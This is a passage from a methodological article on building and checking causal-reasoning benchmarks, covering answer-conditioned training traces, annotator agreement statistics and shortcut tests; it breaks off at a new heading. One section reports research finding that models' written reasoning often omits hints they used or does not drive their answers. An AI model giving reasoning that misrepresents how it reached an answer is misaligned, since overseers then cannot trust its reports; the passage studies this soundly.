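*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model on deliberately damaged mathematical traces. Wrong digits and wrong final answers did little harm to the model's performance, but inserting, deleting or shuffling steps did a lot. If a model learns mainly from the structure of a trace, it could easily learn to write "wait" out of habit, even after a correct conclusion.

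#### Traces written with the answer in view

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of giving the answer to the model that writes the traces. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems both from the problem alone and with the answer supplied, along with a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

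On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on the blind solutions scored 95.1% and the other scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. All the training solutions had correct answers, so checking final answers would not have revealed the problem.

The prompt's instructions mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first and state it only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3.

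Com² traces may do less damage. The same training caused no measurable loss on two multiple-choice tests, which Lee and colleagues attribute to such questions needing little derivation. Com² questions are also multiple choice, but they are supposed to require several steps, so it isn't clear which result applies.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, fell from 58.1% to 49.5% after training on traces written with the answer in view. But this compares the model before and after training, so the subject matter of the training data could also be responsible for the drop. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is better evidence because its two training sets cover the same problems.

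Peng and colleagues also measured how strongly a visible answer steers the writing of a trace. For each word position t in a trace R, they compared the model's uncertainty H about the next word with and without the answer A in view, given the question Q:

anchoring = average over t of [H(next word | Q, R up to t) − H(next word | Q, A, R up to t)].

If two words are equally likely without the answer, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the answer makes one of them certain, the uncertainty falls to 0, so that position contributes 1 bit to the average.

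Telling a model to hide the answer worsened anchoring, which rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on a rescaled version of this measure, even though the traces shared slightly fewer words with the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The Com² prompt for direct questions includes a similar instruction, not to show which chain GPT-4o-mini is using, and this may also worsen anchoring.

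Anchoring fell to 33.3 when the model first outlined abstract steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack", without results, and then wrote the trace from the outline. This would be an easy change to Com², whose named actions look much like these steps. GPT-4o-mini would choose the actions first and fill them in afterwards.

A more thorough solution is to give a model the finished question without the chain or the answer, and keep its reasoning only if it chooses the correct option. This filter works well in mathematics, because few wrong arguments end in the right number. But with four options, a model that guesses has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being right at least once in four attempts. GPT-4o-mini answered only 31.4% of the intervention questions correctly, so many of the traces kept this way could be lucky guesses, and someone would still have to check the reasoning.

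### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, even if it didn't have the answer in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

A common test of a trace's faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the hint when the model uses it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that reasoning models' traces did so in only 1–20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites a later study of 12 open models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Planted hints are artificial,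 but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that estimates which word the internal state points to at each position in a text. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. "Canberra" is already the tool's top estimate at the question mark, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning.

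A single example can't show how often this happens, or whether the model's answer depends on what it writes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested that dependence with an intervention in Pearl's sense. They gave Qwen3-4B puzzles made of facts about invented words. The model had to look up the facts one after another and write down each result. They then replaced the model's internal activity at one written step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to the one the new result implies.

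This happened for 76.9% of the steps. When they instead edited the step's text, which is easier and more common, the answer changed 88.2% of the time. Text editing therefore overstates how much a model relies on its steps, and the gap was largest, at 20 points, on the easiest puzzles. The smaller model Qwen3-1.7B relied on 68% of its steps in two-step puzzles but only 30% in six-step ones.

Models can't solve these invented-word puzzles from memory, but they may know at once that a tipped bottle spills. Written steps could therefore matter less for commonsense questions, though we can't conclude that from the puzzles alone.

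A builder could test it with the bridge question in which a free ferry lands beside the shops. Suppose a trained model writes that customers can still reach the shops and chooses the option that riverside cafés hire more staff. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and observes how it continues. The builder could likewise change the step to "customers can no longer reach the shops". A model that relies on the step should now choose the option that some shops close. If it still chooses the cafés, it may have ignored the step or detected that it contradicts the question, and the reasoning it writes next might show which.

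### Checking a trace step by step

A checker can't tell from the text alone whether a trace describes how a model really reached its answer. As *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains, a consistent chain of steps could be genuine reasoning or an explanation added afterwards. But a checker can tell whether the argument is sound, which is what matters if the trace is there to explain the answer. A possible procedure is:

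1. Remove the conclusion and any mention of the correct letter. Give the checker the question, the options and the rest of the trace, and ask which option it supports.
2. Mark each factual claim as stated in the item, common knowledge, or new.
3. Find the first inference that would not convince someone who didn't know the answer.
4. For every correction, find the earlier error that it corrects.

The checker should see the answer key only after finishing these steps, so that they can't use the answer to fill gaps in the argument. Peng and colleagues used a similar procedure with two language models as judges. Each judge rated 500 traces per method, first on whether the trace could stand on its own and then, after seeing the answer, on how much the answer seemed to have driven the trace.

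Human annotators rated 88% of the Com² traces they saw as reliable, but the printed trace for the Beryl Coronet would fail this procedure.

| Claim in the trace | Source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur was holding the coronet, so he is a suspect | The item | None |
| Lucy Parr had a sweetheart who could have been involved | New | The item doesn't mention a sweetheart |
| A man in boots left footprints in the snow | New | The item leaves out this clue |
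| The man was Sir George Burnwell | Inference | Any man could have worn boots |
| Burnwell framed Arthur | New | This doesn't happen in Conan Doyle's story either |

The trace reaches the official answer, and its correction is real because the police first accuse Arthur and then change their minds. But it fails at the step from the boots to Burnwell, which needs the missing evidence of Burnwell's shoes.

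The corrected version of Sarah's question, about a person who ignores a worsening toothache, needs only a short trace: "A toothache that has been getting worse for a month is probably not a passing irritation. A common cause is decay, which doesn't heal by itself once it has made a hole in the tooth. If nobody treats it, the decay can reach the nerve and infect the root, and after a year there may be too little of the tooth left to save." The trace has no "wait" because there was no mistake to correct. The facts about teeth are common knowledge, and a reader can choose the right option without being told which it is.

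## Checking questions with human annotators

Annotators can check a benchmark item in three ways, depending on what they see. In blind answering, they see only the question and the options, as a model does. In key verification, they also see the answer key, or something that reveals it, and judge whether the key is right. In trace rating, they read the slow-thinking trace and judge whether its argument is sound.

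An item can pass one check and fail another. Annotators who answer Sarah's question without seeing the official answer might expect her to feel better, because most minor symptoms go away. If they then learn that the official answer is a sudden health crisis, they might accept it as possible. If they also read the trace, which adds that her symptoms are persistent and serious, they might find the answer completely convincing. Researchers often report a single human score for a benchmark, which means little unless readers know which check produced it.

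### What the Com² annotators saw

Xiong and colleagues hired three annotators with a background in causal inference and commonsense reasoning, paid them $10 an hour, and drew 100 random items each from Com²-main and Com²-hard. The annotators also rated the traces of all 200 items.

| What the annotators judged | Items | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, Com²-main | 100 | 92% correct | 94% |
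| Answers, Com²-hard | 100 | 90% correct | 91% |
| Traces | 200 | 88% reliable | 90% |

The annotators could see the causal graphs while they answered, and the correct answer is supposed to be the last event of a chain, except in decision questions. An annotator can therefore use the chain about the closed bridge to pick "some shops close" by matching it to the end of the chain, without considering whether the shops really would close. If GPT-4o-mini had written a chain that ended with the shops getting busier, the annotator could pick that option in the same way and also be marked correct.

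The 92% therefore measures how consistent the items are with their graphs, and isn't an estimate of human performance. Checking this consistency is useful because it can expose an answer key that doesn't follow from its chain, or a second option that fits equally well. The best model averaged 61.4% on Com²-main without the graphs. To compare people with models, Xiong and colleagues would have to give the graphs to both or to neither.

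It is less clear what the annotators saw for Com²-hard. The procedure for those items extracts a culprit and a list of facts from each detective story but doesn't build a causal graph. If the annotators saw the solution, they could have chosen Burnwell as the coronet thief without any evidence that he was at the house.

Reading an argument for or against an answer can also change how plausible people find it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against answers to 100 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. People rated the answer from 1 to 5 after reading an argument, and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from people who had read no argument. An argument for a distractor raised its average rating by almost half a point. An argument against the correct answer lowered its rating by 1.39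 points on Social IQa and 1.08 on CommonsenseQA.

On Social IQa, distractors averaged 2.81 when people had read an argument in their favour, higher than the 2.72 for correct answers when people had read an argument against them. Even arguments for the correct answers slightly lowered their ratings, perhaps because they called obvious answers merely plausible. A Com² trace argues for one option and against the others, so annotators should choose an answer before reading it.

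Annotators also agree more when they all see the same suggestion. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled quotations from community conversations on topics such as vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation. Without suggestions, all five applied 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, all five applied 38% of them.

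The suggestions also raised GPT-4's score against the workers' majority labels from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, although GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. The effect might be smaller for Com², because most of its questions are less subjective than this task and specialists might be harder to influence. But the three Com² annotators worked from the same graphs, which would have pushed them towards the same answers.

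### Agreement beyond chance

Xiong and colleagues don't say which agreement statistic they report, but it is probably raw agreement. Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one judgement is much more common than the others. Two annotators who approve nearly every item will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the questions.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The usual statistic for two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

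κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find pₑ, multiply the shares of items that the two annotators put in each category, and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Fleiss's kappa extends this to three or more annotators. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, explains that it requires the same number of judgements for every item. If n annotators judge item i and nᵢⱼ of them choose category j, the agreement on that item is

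Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

which is the share of pairs of annotators who agree. The average of Pᵢ over all items is pₒ. Chance agreement is pₑ = Σⱼ qⱼ², where qⱼ is the share of all judgements that fall in category j, and the formula for κ stays the same.

Gwet's AC1, a newer alternative, also keeps that formula but replaces the chance term with

pₑ = Σⱼ qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of categories. With two categories, this is simply 2q(1 − q).

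#### The 94% as an illustration

The significance of 94% agreement depends on what the annotators were comparing, which Xiong and colleagues don't specify. For illustration, if the annotators judged whether each answer was right or wrong, and 92% of their verdicts were "right", the agreement expected by chance would be 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa would be (0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.59. If they instead chose among four options, each used equally often, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.25, and kappa would be 0.92.

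| What the 94% compares | Statistic | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong verdicts | Kappa | 0.853 | 0.59 |
| Right or wrong verdicts | AC1 | 0.147 | 0.93 |
| Choices among four options | Kappa | 0.250 | 0.92 |

On a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.59 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.92 as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

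To illustrate the lower figure, suppose three annotators each judge the same 100 items. All three are right on 87 items and wrong on 4, exactly one is wrong on 6, and exactly two are wrong on 3. Then 24 of the 300 verdicts are wrong, or 8%. The annotators all agree on 91 items, and on each of the other 9 only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so pₒ = (91 + 9 × ⅓) / 100 = 0.94.

In this example, if one annotator gets an item wrong, the chance that a second annotator also does is 63%, compared with 8% if their mistakes were unrelated. Kappa measures where 63% falls between 8% and 100%, which is about 59% of the way. The annotators agree fairly well about which items are bad, but much less well than the raw agreement of 94% suggests.

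In this example, a majority of annotators also rejects the answer key on 7 items, even with the graphs available. With other sets of verdicts that have the same totals, this number could range from 5 to 11. These items most need rechecking, but the published percentages don't identify them.

The term "raw agreement" has two meanings. James defines it for pairs of annotators, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the share of items on which all annotators agree. If all three Com² annotators gave the same verdict on 94% of items, agreement between pairs would be 96% and kappa would rise to 0.73.

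The trace ratings are easier to interpret because "reliable" or "not reliable" is naturally a binary judgment. With 88% of the ratings positive and 90% pairwise agreement, kappa would be 0.53. But Xiong and colleagues don't define "reliable", so the annotators may have used different standards.

#### Kappa or AC1

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one category accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Such imbalance is common in benchmark checks because most items pass.

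*A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives several examples from psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa was much lower than the proportion of patients the raters agreed on. Two raters assessed 19 patients for histrionic personality disorder. They agreed that 17 didn't have it and 1 did, and disagreed about 1. Kappa was 0.64 and AC1 was 0.94. For antisocial personality disorder, the same raters disagreed about 2 of the 19 patients, and kappa fell to 0.44 while AC1 only fell to 0.87. In another case, two raters agreed on 7 of 8 patients, but one never diagnosed the disorder, so kappa was 0.

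Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, prefer AC1 because it stays closer to raw agreement. But that closeness is a drawback when looking for bad items. If two annotators each approve 92% of items at random without reading them, they will agree about 85.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.83. The Landis and Koch scale, if applied to AC1, would rate this as almost perfect agreement.

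When annotators judge items right or wrong, a benchmark builder should therefore report kappa along with the counts behind it, such as how many items all annotators approved, how many they all rejected and how many they disagreed on. AC1 can also be useful. When annotators answer the questions without seeing the key, the builder should calculate kappa from the options they chose and separately report how often those options matched the key.

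### How much 100 items can show

Even a perfect check of 100 items leaves uncertainty about the other 2,400 in Com²-main. If annotators answer 92 of 100 random items correctly, a 95% confidence interval for their accuracy on the whole set is about 85% to 96%. That is precise enough to rule out the possibility that a third of the items don't match their graphs.

The estimate is much less precise for each question type. Xiong and colleagues don't say how the 100 items were divided among the five types, but an even split would give 20 of each. If annotators answered 18 of 20 transition items correctly, the interval would run from about 70% to 97%, so between 3% and 30% of the transition items could be inconsistent with their graphs. Com²-hard has three types, so an even split would give about 33 items each, and 30 correct answers would give an interval from 76% to 97%.

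This matters because most of the conclusions about Com² compare types, for example that models do worse on interventions than on counterfactuals. The printed samples show that one type can have a fault that another doesn't. If 10% of the items of one type had a fault, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that a check of 20 of them included no faulty items.

| Items checked per type | 95% interval if 90% pass |
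|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% |
| 100 | 83–94% |
| 200 | 85–93% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 100 items. The intervals account only for the choice of items, but three other annotators might have answered the same items differently.

Agreement statistics also have sampling errors, which can be very large. In the histrionic disorder example, kappa was 0.64 with a standard error of 0.33, so the 95% interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement figure.

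### Reviewers and test-takers in METER

Li and colleagues used people more extensively for METER and kept item review separate from test-taking. They recruited nine undergraduates with a background in language processing and gave them written guidelines and examples. Three of them reviewed each item at every stage.

| Stage | What the reviewers did | Rule | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event pairs | Looked for unclear, wrong or incomplete descriptions | One rejection removes the pair | 0.78 |
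| Editing | Two edited the item and fixed errors found by the third | Vote of all three | 0.71 |
| Filtering | Judged the edited item against five standards | Majority vote | 0.75 |

The five standards were that the question fits its causal level, the question and answer rely only on the passage, the wording is clear, the correct option is accurate and complete, and each distractor has its intended fault.

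METER's agreement figures are easier to interpret because Li and colleagues name the statistic. If 65% of the votes at the filtering stage were in favour, matching the share of event pairs that became finished entries, a kappa of 0.75 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 89%. This is lower than the 94% for Com², but it would be better evidence that reviewers can tell good items from bad ones, because METER's reviewers rejected far more items. The kappa for editing is harder to interpret because editors can change a sentence in many ways, and Li and colleagues don't explain which categories they compared.

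The voting rule matters as much as the agreement between reviewers. Suppose each reviewer rejects a bad item with probability 0.7 and a good one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If one rejection is enough, three reviewers remove 97% of the bad items but also 27% of the good ones. A majority vote removes 78% of the bad items and only 3% of the good ones. The stricter rule makes sense early on, when candidates are easy to produce, and METER used it at that stage.

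Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. James distinguishes reliability, meaning that annotators are consistent, from validity, meaning that they measure the right thing. The METER question about Aimery of Cyprus passed every stage of checking, even though its supposed cause came months after the effect.

To measure human performance, Li and colleagues drew 100 random entries from the finished benchmark. Five students answered the questions independently and scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0% at the three levels. They used only the passage and had no access to annotations or answers, so their scores can fairly be compared with those of models.

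The five students who took the test saw only items that reviewers had already approved, so their scores don't show how many of the original items were good. Li and colleagues also don't say whether any of the students had been among the nine reviewers. Any who had might have remembered some answers.

Scores may decline from one level to the next because some answer keys are wrong, not because the reasoning is harder. Five students each answered 100 questions per level, giving 500 answers, so the drop from 95.8% to 91.0% amounts to 24 answers. If five counterfactual questions had wrong keys and every student gave the better answer, the result would be 25 errors. The students' individual answers would show whether the errors were concentrated on a few questions or spread over many.

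### When annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because an item is bad, because one of them made a mistake, or because they have different opinions about what would happen. The reason is often unclear from the votes alone. If three people say that Sarah would have a health crisis and two say that she would feel better, the two may have been careless, or they may have imagined that she had a cold.

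Short explanations from annotators help separate errors from real differences in judgment. *VariErr NLI*, a 2024 dataset, uses them for this purpose. It covers 500 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. They could also answer "I don't know", which they did 331 times.

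The same people later judged whether each label and reason was valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adds that this second round took place two months later and that the annotators didn't know who had written what. If an annotator rejects their own earlier reason, the label was probably a mistake. If several people accept the reasons for two different labels, the annotators probably have a real difference of opinion.

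For causal questions, the explanations also show whether people imagined the same situation.

| Votes and explanations | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People assume different facts, such as how ill Sarah was | The question leaves out something important | Add the fact and ask new people |
| People assume the same facts but expect different outcomes | A real difference of opinion | Accept several answers, or remove the item from single-answer scoring |
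| One person disagrees, then rejects their own reason | A mistake | Keep the item |
| Nearly everyone chooses the same distractor | A wrong answer key | Correct the key or remove the item |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because annotators can agree perfectly on an item whose key is wrong. An unclear question can also hide a difference of opinion, so a builder should fix the wording before deciding that people really disagree. For example, if a question doesn't say how wide the river is, an annotator might predict that a ferry service will start after the bridge closes. If people still disagree when the question describes the river, the shops and the length of the closure, more detail may not help. Surveys find such disagreement even about short commonsense statements.

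In their 2024 study of faulty answer keys, Palta and colleagues had five people answer each question, then added five more if no option led by at least two votes. More than a fifth of the questions needed the second group. This approach saves money because clear questions need only five answers. But if ten people are still closely divided, a bare majority isn't a good reason to call one answer correct.

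Annotators with similar backgrounds may agree more without being right more often. James warns that groups of experts can share biases and overlook other interpretations. Both Com² and METER used small groups with related training, and Palta and colleagues mention that all their annotators were based in the United States. Someone from a town where most people walk might judge differently whether local shops would survive a year without passing traffic.

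### A protocol for checking items

A builder of a benchmark like Com² could combine the three checks as follows:

1. Draw at least 100 random items of each type and give each one to five people who took no part in writing it. They see only what a model would see, with the options in random order.
2. Ask for an answer and a one-sentence reason. Besides the normal options, offer "more than one answer fits equally well", "no answer fits" and "the question doesn't make sense". Palta and colleagues recommend an option of the last kind. Anyone who calls an item ambiguous should name the competing answers and the missing fact, so that they can't use the option to avoid thinking.
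3. Save the blind answers, then reveal the key. Ask whether it is right and whether another option is as good. Only after that, show the causal graph and ask whether the item matches its intended type, for example whether an intervention really blocks the link it is supposed to block.
4. Show the trace last, or give it to a different group. Ask the raters to mark the first step that fails instead of giving a general verdict on reliability.
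5. Send every item with a split vote, a majority against the key or an "ambiguous" answer to an adjudicator, who can keep it, repair it, accept several answers or remove it. New people should answer the repaired items blind.
6. Measure human performance with another group after the repairs, and report how many items the adjudicator changed or removed.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classified speakers from short texts, similarly showed annotators a model's labels only after they had made their own judgements. An expert then settled the disagreements. The model caught some labels that people had overlooked, so there is good reason to show its output eventually.

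Step 6 needs a separate group of annotators because filtering automatically raises the original group's score. If five people disagree with the answer key on 15 of 100 items and the builder removes those items, the same five will do very well on the remaining 85. A new group gives a fairer estimate, but only for the filtered benchmark. The first group's blind score is a better guide to the quality of the original items.

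For Com²-main, step 1 would need 2,500 answers, which would cost about $830 at two minutes per answer and $10 an hour. James advises against tight time limits because they can make people rely on superficial judgements and agree for the wrong reasons. A flat payment per item can have a similar effect because it rewards speed, so hourly pay, which Xiong and colleagues used, is better.

The builder should also publish the conditions of the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Under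 the last requirement, Com² would have to report the causal graphs alongside the 92% figure.

The benchmark's builder should release every judgement with an anonymous annotator number, the annotator's reason, the time taken and the version of the item. Other researchers could then calculate agreement on verdicts or on options, find the items whose answer keys most annotators rejected, and rescore models without those items.

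## Testing whether models can answer without causal reasoning

A model may predict that shops will close after a bridge closes because it has reasoned that the longer route will keep customers away. It may also have read many articles about shops that failed after a road closed, or the other options may sound silly. A shortcut is a feature of the wording, the options or remembered text that gives the answer without the intended reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much shortcuts contribute to high scores and whether memory should count as a shortcut.

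### Recall and reasoning

Critics sometimes call language models "causal parrots", a phrase from a 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues. On this view, models repeat causal statements from their training text but cannot reason about causes. Yang and colleagues apply the phrase to a large share of the 39 tasks they reviewed and raise several complaints besides the recall of facts.

A program could do well on multiple-choice questions by choosing the option whose words are most similar to the question's, without considering causes at all. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a word with a vaguer one, such as "cats" with "pets" in questions about feeding an animal, lowered models' accuracy, even though someone who understood the question would hardly notice the change.

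Critics object that many items force a model to name a cause. Without a "neither of these" option, the test can't detect a model that infers causes where there are none. Some items are probably also in the training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized all or much of a well-known collection of cause-effect pairs, and later versions of GPT scored almost perfectly on tasks from an earlier version of one paper. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had improved or had been trained on the tasks.

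The usual reply, which Yang and colleagues partly accept, is that people rely on memory too. They know that a tipped bottle spills without working it out from physics. If recall disqualified an answer, most people would fail a commonsense test. A test should instead check whether the answer changes correctly when the situation does. Someone who understands why the shops close will expect a different outcome if a ferry brings the customers back, but not if the town repaints the ferry.

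*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its motto from the philosopher David Lewis's well-known account of causation, in which a cause is something that makes a difference. On this account, a model's use of memory is a problem only when it gives the remembered answer even though some detail has made that answer wrong.

The reply is the better argument for commonsense benchmarks, but it requires stronger evidence. Scores on ordinary items provide little evidence of how answers change, so researchers need further tests. The tests that take the least work reuse a benchmark's existing items.

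### Hiding part of the item

A benchmark builder can delete the question, show a model only the answer options and ask it to choose. If the options are well written, the model should do no better than always choosing the most common answer letter. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that models beat this baseline significantly in 11 of 12 cases, after seeing only a few worked examples. Larger models tended to do better, so this shortcut may work better as models improve.

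If people write the correct answers and a program writes the distractors, a model may be able to tell them apart by their wording. *Artifacts or Abduction* therefore recommends producing all the text in the same way, and reporting the score a model gets from seeing only the options next to its ordinary score. Com² meets the first recommendation, since GPT-4o-mini writes all the options together, but some options are still obviously wrong, such as "ignore weather warnings" as a way to prevent a balloon accident.

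A good options-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when it also sees the question. The model may also guess the missing question from the options. For example, anyone who reads "some shops near the bridge close" and "the shops near the bridge get busier" can tell that something has happened to a bridge, and choosing between them then takes some causal knowledge.

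Removing every item that a model answers correctly without seeing the question also removes good items that the model guessed by luck. With four options, that would be about a quarter of the good items. If builders remove an item only when three models all answer it correctly without the question, and the models guess independently, they lose about 1.6% (0.25³) of the good items.

For causal items, hiding only the detail that is supposed to matter is more useful. In the bridge question with a free ferry beside the shops, the builder could delete the ferry. The correct answer should then change from the cafés hiring more staff to the shops closing. A model that still chooses the cafés wasn't using the ferry. If the correct answer stays the same without the ferry, the item is faulty, as in the version where both chains end with closed shops. METER also withheld text, but it tested event pairs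 without their passages, before anyone had written the questions.

### Using text newer than the model

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe 2024 from BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. They tested four models whose training data ended in August 2023 or earlier, so the models could not have memorized the articles.

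GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, each with a short background passage. For the easy version, it imitated items from an older collection of causal questions. For the hard version, it summarized an article, listed several cause-and-effect pairs from it, made up some false pairs, and combined the true and false pairs into multiple-choice questions. Each version has 3,461 items. The table compares percentage accuracy on both versions with that on two older benchmarks.

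| Model | COPA (2011) | e-CARE (2022) | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1 | 86.1 | 75.8 | 69.2 |

Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 retrieves causal knowledge from the model's memory or from the prompt, and level 2 derives causal knowledge that is new to the model. Every model did worse on the fresh questions, so Chi and colleagues conclude that the models of the time were capable only of level 1.

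The drop is real, but the freshness of the questions may not be the cause. COPA and e-CARE have two options per item, so a guesser scores 50%. CausalProbe probably has four, since the number of correct answers in its multiple-answer version ranges from one to four, and a guesser would then score 25%. Scores can be adjusted for guessing with the formula (score − chance) / (1 − chance). On e-CARE and the easy version of CausalProbe, this gives 72% and 68% for Claude 3 Opus, 63% and 64% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 56% and 62% for LLaMA 3, and 37% and 49% for LLaMA 2. Three of the four models would then have done better on the fresh questions. The three stronger models still score much higher on COPA, but its items are also much shorter and simpler.

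Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that CausalProbe's text was new to the models by measuring the probabilities that two open models assigned to its least likely words. The method assumes that unfamiliar text contains more improbable words. But the least likely words were less improbable in CausalProbe than in COPA (for LLaMA 3, the least likely tenth scored 9.0 against 16.6, where higher means less probable). Chi and colleagues took the lower score as a sign that the text was new, but under the method's assumption it suggests the opposite. The difference may only reflect COPA's short sentences, which give a model little context for predicting words. The publication dates are better evidence that CausalProbe's text was new to the models.

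Faulty questions explain only a little of the drop in scores. Volunteers answered 260 of the hard questions, with three people answering each one, and at least two of the three were right on 232. Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on those 232 questions, about four points higher than on the full set.

The multiple-answer version partly addresses the complaint about forced choices. About 85% of Claude 3 Opus's answers to it contained no wrong options, so the model wasn't naming causes indiscriminately. However, an answer could meet this standard with just one correct option, and all four models struggled to find every correct option.

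Fresh articles can still describe familiar patterns, since a flood in 2024 closes schools for the same reasons as a flood in 1994. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have read about similar events. Models have also now had plenty of time to train on the news of early 2024, so those articles may no longer be new to them. A better design would apply the same procedure to articles from before and after a model's training ended. This would keep the number of options and the style of the questions the same, making any remaining gap in performance much easier to attribute to memory.

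### Retelling the story

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models take whichever event a story mentions first as the cause. They had a language model turn chains of events into stories, each told either in causal order or in reverse. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The reversed story starts with the fundraiser, explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and ends with the exhibition.

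Each story has the same causal chain whether it is told forwards or backwards, and the text states every link. Researchers who hadn't seen the original chains recovered the right order for 98 of 100 stories. GPT-4o did very well on stories told forwards and much worse on those told backwards, especially when the chains were long. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor giving it worked examples helped much.

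One change did raise accuracy on backwards stories to the level for forwards ones. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal graph, then read the answers off the graph themselves. The improvement disappeared when they gave the graph back to GPT-4o along with the story and let it answer. GPT-4o could evidently find the right order but didn't use it when answering with the story available.

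A model that passes this test may still rely on phrases such as "because of" and "led to". To rule that out, a benchmark builder would need stories that leave some causes unstated, but readers would then be less likely to agree on the answers.

For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took 1,600 questions in English and Chinese about how an everyday scene continues, and made seven variants of each. In one original, a lady walks up to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the right continuation is that she lifts the weight over her head. The variants include a paraphrase, a question about why she is doing it, a jumbled version to put in order, and a version in which she has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout, so that none of the usual continuations fits.

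Of the strongest models, GPT-4o had the smallest drop, from 90.0% on the original questions to 76.1% on the variants. People scored 96.0% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants, so the variants were no harder for them. Models had little trouble with paraphrases. They did worst when "not" was added, as in "The lady will not…", which makes the least plausible continuation the correct answer. Average accuracy on these questions was 9.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Models mostly chose what the lady *would* do, as one would expect if they largely ignored the "not".

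The open models' scores also depended on how they were questioned. In the main test, the researchers calculated which option each model rated the most probable continuation, rather than asking it for an answer. When they instead gave three worked examples and asked for reasoning in English, the open models' average on all variants rose from 44.8% to 65.5%. Some of the original weakness was therefore a failure to understand the task.

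Only one of the seven variants is about what would happen if events went differently, and its published example is doubtful. The lady decides not to lift the barbell, and the answer marked correct is that she "swings and lands in her arms". It seems at least as likely that she pulls the barbell forward. The high human scores suggest that most items are clearer than this one, but benchmark builders who use this variant should have people check its items separately.

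### Asking nearly the same question twice

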